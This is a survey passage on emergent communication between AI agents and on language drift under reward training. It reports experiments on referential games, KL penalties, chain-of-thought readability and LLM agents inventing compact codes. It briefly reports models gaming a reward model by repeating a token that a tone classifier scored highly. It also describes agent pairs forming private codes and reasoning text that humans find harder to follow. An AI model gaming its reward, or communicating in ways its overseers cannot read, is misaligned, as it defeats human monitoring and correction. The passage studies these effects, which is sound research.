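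Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, explain mathematically why training agents to pick out a target does so little to give their messages sensible meanings. In their version of the game, the speaker sees only the target. Let *p*(*m*) be the share of pictures that get message *m*. An ideal listener can identify the target unless the distractor would have got the same message, which happens with probability Σ *p*(*m*)². The speaker does best by making this sum as small as possible, which means using all messages equally often. The sum doesn't depend on which pictures share a message, so the speaker can do just as well by grouping dogs with skyscrapers, provided the listener can learn the grouping.

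If the listener instead has to reconstruct the picture, and is penalized more the further its reconstruction is from the original, the best codes must use the same message for similar pictures. In an experiment with drawings of shapes, pictures that shared a message varied 48% less than pictures grouped at random when the agents had trained on reconstruction, and 18% less when they had trained on picking the target. However, the agents trained on reconstruction picked the target from 41 candidates only 32% of the time, compared with 62% for those trained to pick it.

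Another remedy is closer to the 2016 game. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, trained agents to find a photograph among 128, and gave each agent its own cropped, recoloured and blurred version. These agents scored 81% to 82% on new photographs and at chance, which is under 1%, on noise. Agents trained on identical photographs scored 43% or 85% on noise, depending on whether they shared a vision network. Altering photographs needs no human labels, whereas in the different-picture game someone must first label which pictures show the same thing, such as dogs. Some of the symbols stood for recognisable things with no single English word, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors.

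The number of distractors also matters. When Dessì and colleagues retrained the informed speaker with 127 distractors, it scored only 31% on photographs and no better than chance on noise, even without altered pictures. The agents may therefore be able to communicate about noise partly because the two-picture game can be won with a single comparison.

*Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021) had the speaker describe a whole set of pictures, such as several red triangles, to a listener who saw other examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the match between messages and concepts rose from 0.04 to 0.66 for shapes and from 0.05 to 0.26 for photographs of birds. Showing the agents different pictures of a single target helped with the birds but not with the shapes.

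More recent work studies larger groups. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), in which agents communicate by sketching, found that training in larger groups makes the sketches easier for agents from other groups to understand. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues trained populations whose members took turns as speaker and listener, and learned to imitate the speakers they heard. With ten agents and photographs of celebrities, two agents describing the same scene chose the same symbol 83% of the time. Without imitation, the figure was 68%. With fixed roles it was 14%, because listeners learned each speaker's private code. Shared codes were also easier for newcomers, who needed about half as many games to learn the language of the most imitative populations.

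The agents within a population agreed on their symbols, but the symbols did not match human words. Toquebiau and colleagues compared the symbols with labels that people had given the photographs, and found that each symbol covered a combination of traits. One went with smiling, young, blond faces, and another with grey-haired men who were not young.

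## 2019 to 2026: text-trained models, communication rewards and language drift

Most of the agents described so far started without a human language, and researchers tried to steer their codes towards one. The alternative is to start with a model that has already learned English from human text and use reward only to teach it what to say. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni planned something close to this in May 2016 to keep agents from drifting into a language of their own. Later experiments showed that agents can drift even when they start with good English.

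### Translation networks that lost their English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela turned translation into a communication game. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Lee and colleagues first trained both networks on human translations of TED talks, then trained them together on picture captions. The first network's reward was the log probability that the second gave to the correct German caption, so the reward did not depend on the English being good.

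They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the TED talks | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both networks, reward for the German | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| The same, plus reward for probable English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| The same, plus reward for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

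The German improved while the English became garbled. For an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five times. The second network still produced German that described an older man looking at the table. One pair used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of 35 captions, though nothing in the training data linked the two words.

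Language drift is the movement of agents' messages away from human language during training by reward. A reward for probable English restored much of the grammar, but a probable sentence can still be wrong. The picture reward helped with meaning, because a separate network checked whether the English matched the photograph. With both rewards, the networks kept most of their English and also produced the best German.

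### The 2016 plan put to the test

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), from DeepMind, came closest to carrying out the 2016 plan. It used the same two-picture game, but its speakers sent whole sentences. The pictures were artificial scenes, many showing two characters called Mike and Jenny, and each had about six captions written by people. On difficult pairs, where the two pictures were similar, people who heard a random human caption of the target chose correctly 81% of the time. This rose to 97% when the human speaker could see both pictures and pick the most useful caption.

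They trained several speakers, each with its own artificial listener, and then collected 400 judgements from people for each speaker. On the difficult pairs, the results were:

| Speaker's training | Success with its partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward, with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
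| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Reward selects from a frozen model's captions | 83% | 86% |

The first speaker learned the way the 2016 agents did, and people could only guess what it meant. The fifth speaker, which learned from captions and the game at the same time, is closest to the original plan. It did worse with people than a captioning model that had never played the game.

The most successful speaker kept the two kinds of learning apart. A captioning model, whose weights no longer changed, proposed 20 captions of the target. A small network then learned from reward which one to send, choosing caption *s* with probability proportional to

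*p*(target | *s*, both pictures) × *p*(*s* | target picture).

The first factor is the speaker's learned estimate of how a listener would respond. The second comes from the captioning model and favours natural descriptions. Reward could change the choice of sentence but not the model that wrote the sentences.

Freezing the captioning model may not account for the whole gap between 69% and 86%, because the selecting speaker was given both pictures, while the speakers that learned captions first and then trained on reward were given only the target. Selection also works only if the model generates a useful caption, and Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman expected it to do poorly with a general language model whose sentences might not fit the situation.

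### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty is a training cost that grows as a model's output probabilities move away from those of the original text-trained model. Let π₀(*m*) be the probability that the original model produces message *m*, π(*m*) the probability after further training, and *R*(*m*) the reward. In its usual form, training maximises

E[*R*(*m*)] − β Σ π(*m*) ln(π(*m*)/π₀(*m*)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to messages, and β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. If each message has a fixed reward, the best π(*m*) is proportional to π₀(*m*) exp(*R*(*m*)/β). A message that the original model would almost never produce therefore needs a much higher reward than other messages to become common.

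Suppose the original model writes a normal caption 99% of the time and gibberish 1% of the time. A win earns a reward of 1 and a loss −1. Captions win 78% of rounds, for an average reward of 0.56, while gibberish wins every round because the listener has learned to decode it perfectly. With a penalty weight of β = 1, gibberish rises from 1% to only 1.5% of messages. With β = 0.1, it rises to 45%. β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a move away from familiar language, so a small β can still allow a lot of drift.

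### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman distinguish structural drift, which is a loss of fluency or grammar, from drift in literal meaning and drift in interpretation. They measured structural drift by the log probability that a separate language model assigned to the messages. This was −8.6 for the captioning model, −11.8 after reward training with the KL penalty and −442 after reward training without it. One message from the model trained without the penalty began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping".

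In semantic drift, a message no longer describes the target correctly. One speaker used "tree" for the ground, much as Lee's networks used "punk" for a child.

Pragmatic drift can occur even when a sentence is grammatical and true, because the artificial listener infers something from it that a person would not. To isolate this drift, the researchers let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target. When reward changed only the choice of caption, the speaker succeeded 88% of the time with the artificial listener and 92% with people. When reward also adjusted both agents' vision networks, success with the listener rose to 96%, but success with people fell to 88%.

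In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". This was true of both pictures, so a person had to guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture. This is a private agreement like the two-symbol code of 2016, but its messages are ordinary English sentences. A KL penalty on wording does little to prevent this, because the wording has not changed.

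The researchers trained a listener on human captions in advance and kept it fixed so that it could not take part in such an agreement. With that listener, the speaker with the KL penalty improved from 69% to 75% when tested with people. The selecting speaker hardly changed, at 87%.

### The 2016 argument and modern language models

"Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning" (May 2016) held that learning to refer to things requires interaction. The captioning model is evidence against the strong form of that claim, because it was trained without a listener and people still understood its captions nearly as well as a random human caption. However, it could not adapt its captions to the other picture, and reward helped with that.

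By 2020, larger models that had only learned to predict the next word could answer questions and continue a dialogue, which the 2016 argument gave little reason to expect. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, still objected that such models learn to predict words, whereas people use language to coordinate. That is true of the training task, but Weston's dialogues had already shown that predicting the next reply can teach a model what a speaker means.

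Developers nevertheless train their assistants further. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, provide a small-scale measure of what this adds. They took three text-trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights and trained each on mathematics problems in two ways. Supervised training used worked solutions, while reward training gave a point for a correct final answer. The percentages of correct final answers were:

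| Model | Before | After reward training | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 20% | 79% | 63% |

Qwen's starting score understates how often it found the right answer. In a further 41% of cases its first answer was right, but it went on to write and answer new questions, so its last answer was wrong. About two thirds of its gain from reward came from learning to stop. This partly fits the 2016 argument, because ending one's turn is a conversational skill that text prediction had not reliably produced. But worked examples, which are a form of passive learning, also taught this skill, and Llama and Gemma gained more from them than from reward.

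Assistants also learn from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains on that network's scores, usually with a KL penalty. This combines human text with reward, as the 2016 plan did, but it differs from the referential game because the reward model grades an answer instead of acting on it, and usually stays fixed while the language model trains. The closest match in the 2020 experiment is the fixed listener. Keeping the reward model fixed prevents the two networks from building a code together, but the language model can still exploit the reward model's errors. Sullivan and Koller mention models that learned to repeat a single token because a classifier of emotional tone scored it highly.

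### Drift in written reasoning

Sullivan and Koller focus on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. When reward depends only on the final answer, the model has to make use of this text but no listener has to understand it, so even less keeps it close to human language than in a referential game.

To test how readable the reasoning remained, they repeated each kind of training five times per model, for a total of 30 runs. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points and asked three other language models to guess the answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. They then scored the difference between reward-trained and supervised models, with a negative score meaning that the reward-trained reasoning was harder to follow. The score was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and 0.02 for Qwen, and the pattern held when they compared versions with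 similar accuracy.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour, since Qwen could already solve many of the problems. The Llama and Gemma runs also drifted in different directions. Reward-trained copies of the same model had more trouble following each other's reasoning than supervised copies did, which resembles how each pair of agents in 2016 had its own code.

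Three models and one set of problems are weak evidence for a general rule about new behaviour. The test also doesn't separate the language of the reasoning from its order, so reasoning written entirely in plain English scores badly if the answer appears only in the last line.

The paper's proofs use a precise definition of drift. For a prompt *x*, let *P* be the probabilities with which people would write each combination of reasoning and answer, and π the model's probabilities. Drift is

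LD(π) = E[KL(*P*(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))],

averaged over prompts. It is large when the model rarely writes what people would write.

Sullivan and Koller prove that training on outcomes alone permits unlimited drift, because the reward depends only on the total probability of the right answer, whatever reasoning precedes it. Suppose people use a certain line of reasoning half the time and the model uses it with probability π. That line of reasoning then contributes ½ ln(½/π) to the drift, which is 6.6 if the model uses it once in a million cases and 10.0 if it does so once in a billion. The drift can keep growing without any loss of reward, as long as other text leads to the same answers. The proof concerns what the reward allows, and it does not cover training with a KL penalty.

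Supervised training, by contrast, has a finite limit. The proof assumes that the source of the examples gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. A model that made some text almost impossible would then have an enormous loss on the examples, which training rules out. The limit can still be large. If people write some text a thousand times as often as the examples contain it, the limit this argument guarantees is at least a thousand times the starting loss. Sullivan and Koller note that a particular supervised run may drift more than a reward run.

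They claim that limiting drift necessarily limits reward, and that developers may therefore have to choose between capable models and readable reasoning. The theorem is correct under its definition of drift, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model copies their reasoning word for word. If the model is also wrong 10% of the time, its drift is zero. If it is wrong 1% of the time, its drift is 0.14, and if it is wrong one time in a million, its drift is 1.06. The drift grows only because the model is right more often than people are.

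Sullivan and Koller concede that the divergence can be entirely in the answers, but argue that if a model gives correct answers after the faulty reasoning people would write, the meaning of that reasoning must have changed. However, a model can also improve by writing correct reasoning that people seldom find. Under the definition, a clear proof that few people could have discovered counts as drift, even though anyone with the training could read it.

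How much a readability constraint lowers performance in practice is therefore an empirical question, and the paper has no experiment on it. It cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing made the text more readable but lowered performance. Lee and colleagues found the opposite in translation, where constraints on the English raised the German score from 24.5 to 27.9. A constraint can lower the best score possible in theory and still help training reach a higher score than it would without the constraint.

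### Language models as players

In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) also returned to the original game, using two language models as players, with GLM-5 as speaker and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as listener. Neither model's weights changed, but a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, read records of the games and rewrote each player's instructions in separate jobs.

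Each object was a string of four letters drawn from a set of eight, and each message was a string of 12 symbols of two kinds, so there were 4,096 possible objects and 4,096 possible messages. The listener chose among eight candidates. After 1,200 rounds, the players succeeded on 91% of objects they had not met before, compared with 12.5% by chance and 59% for a listener that only matched patterns of repeated letters. They encoded each letter as a three-symbol binary number, and this rule was written in plain English in their instructions, whereas in 2016 researchers had to look for the code in the agents' weights.

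In a harder game the message was too short for separate letter codes, so the players had to treat the whole object as one number in base six. Even after Anand and colleagues changed the set-up to help, only one of ten runs succeeded fully, with 88% on new objects, and the other nine averaged 14%. When GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than Claude, rewrote the listener's instructions, all four runs succeeded. Much of the invention therefore seems to have come from the model that wrote the instructions, and that model already had binary numbers and base six to draw on.

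In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) studied a richer cooperative task. One agent sees the symptoms of a fictional alien and can treat it, while the other has the treatment manual. Both can send messages, and every character they write uses up time. The researchers ran 120 sessions of 15 rounds with three commercial models. The agents kept to English when they had a budget of 2,000 characters, but often invented codes when they had 150 and could discuss earlier rounds. One pair wrote "@L12gA" for an instruction to play a gentle tone at all six faces for 12 seconds, starting on the left. The messages' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model of English predicts them, averaged about 1,700, compared with 320 when the agents had the large budget and no discussions.

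Without the discussions, agents mostly failed under the small budget. The agents could agree on a new language because they already shared one, unlike the speechless elders whose meeting Russell had found absurd. New agents could learn some of the codes just by watching them in use, and even Llama-3.3-70B, which never developed its own code, sometimes did so.

Conventions are much less likely to appear when nothing penalizes long messages. In Wang and colleagues' game with abstract shapes, where GPT-5 pairs formed no conceptual pacts, human pairs cut the content words in their descriptions to about 30% of the starting level by late in the session, while GPT-5 pairs stayed near 90%. The GPT-5 sessions were shorter, averaging 20 rounds against 78 for human pairs, but people had begun to shorten their descriptions by the second mention of a shape.

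### Which 2016 paper later work cites

Later researchers mostly cite the December 2016 paper rather than the May proposal. Lee and colleagues, the DeepMind team of 2020, Anand and colleagues, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues all cite the December paper or its 2017 conference version. Wang and colleagues cite the May proposal, but only in a list of related work. The DeepMind team credits the KL penalty to a 2017 paper by Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov. Sullivan and Koller take the term "language drift" from the DeepMind paper.

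The proposal thus influenced later research on drift mainly through its authors' subsequent papers. There is no similar link to training from human feedback. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman mention a 2019 study of that method as a possible next step for their speakers, which suggests that the two lines of work developed in parallel.
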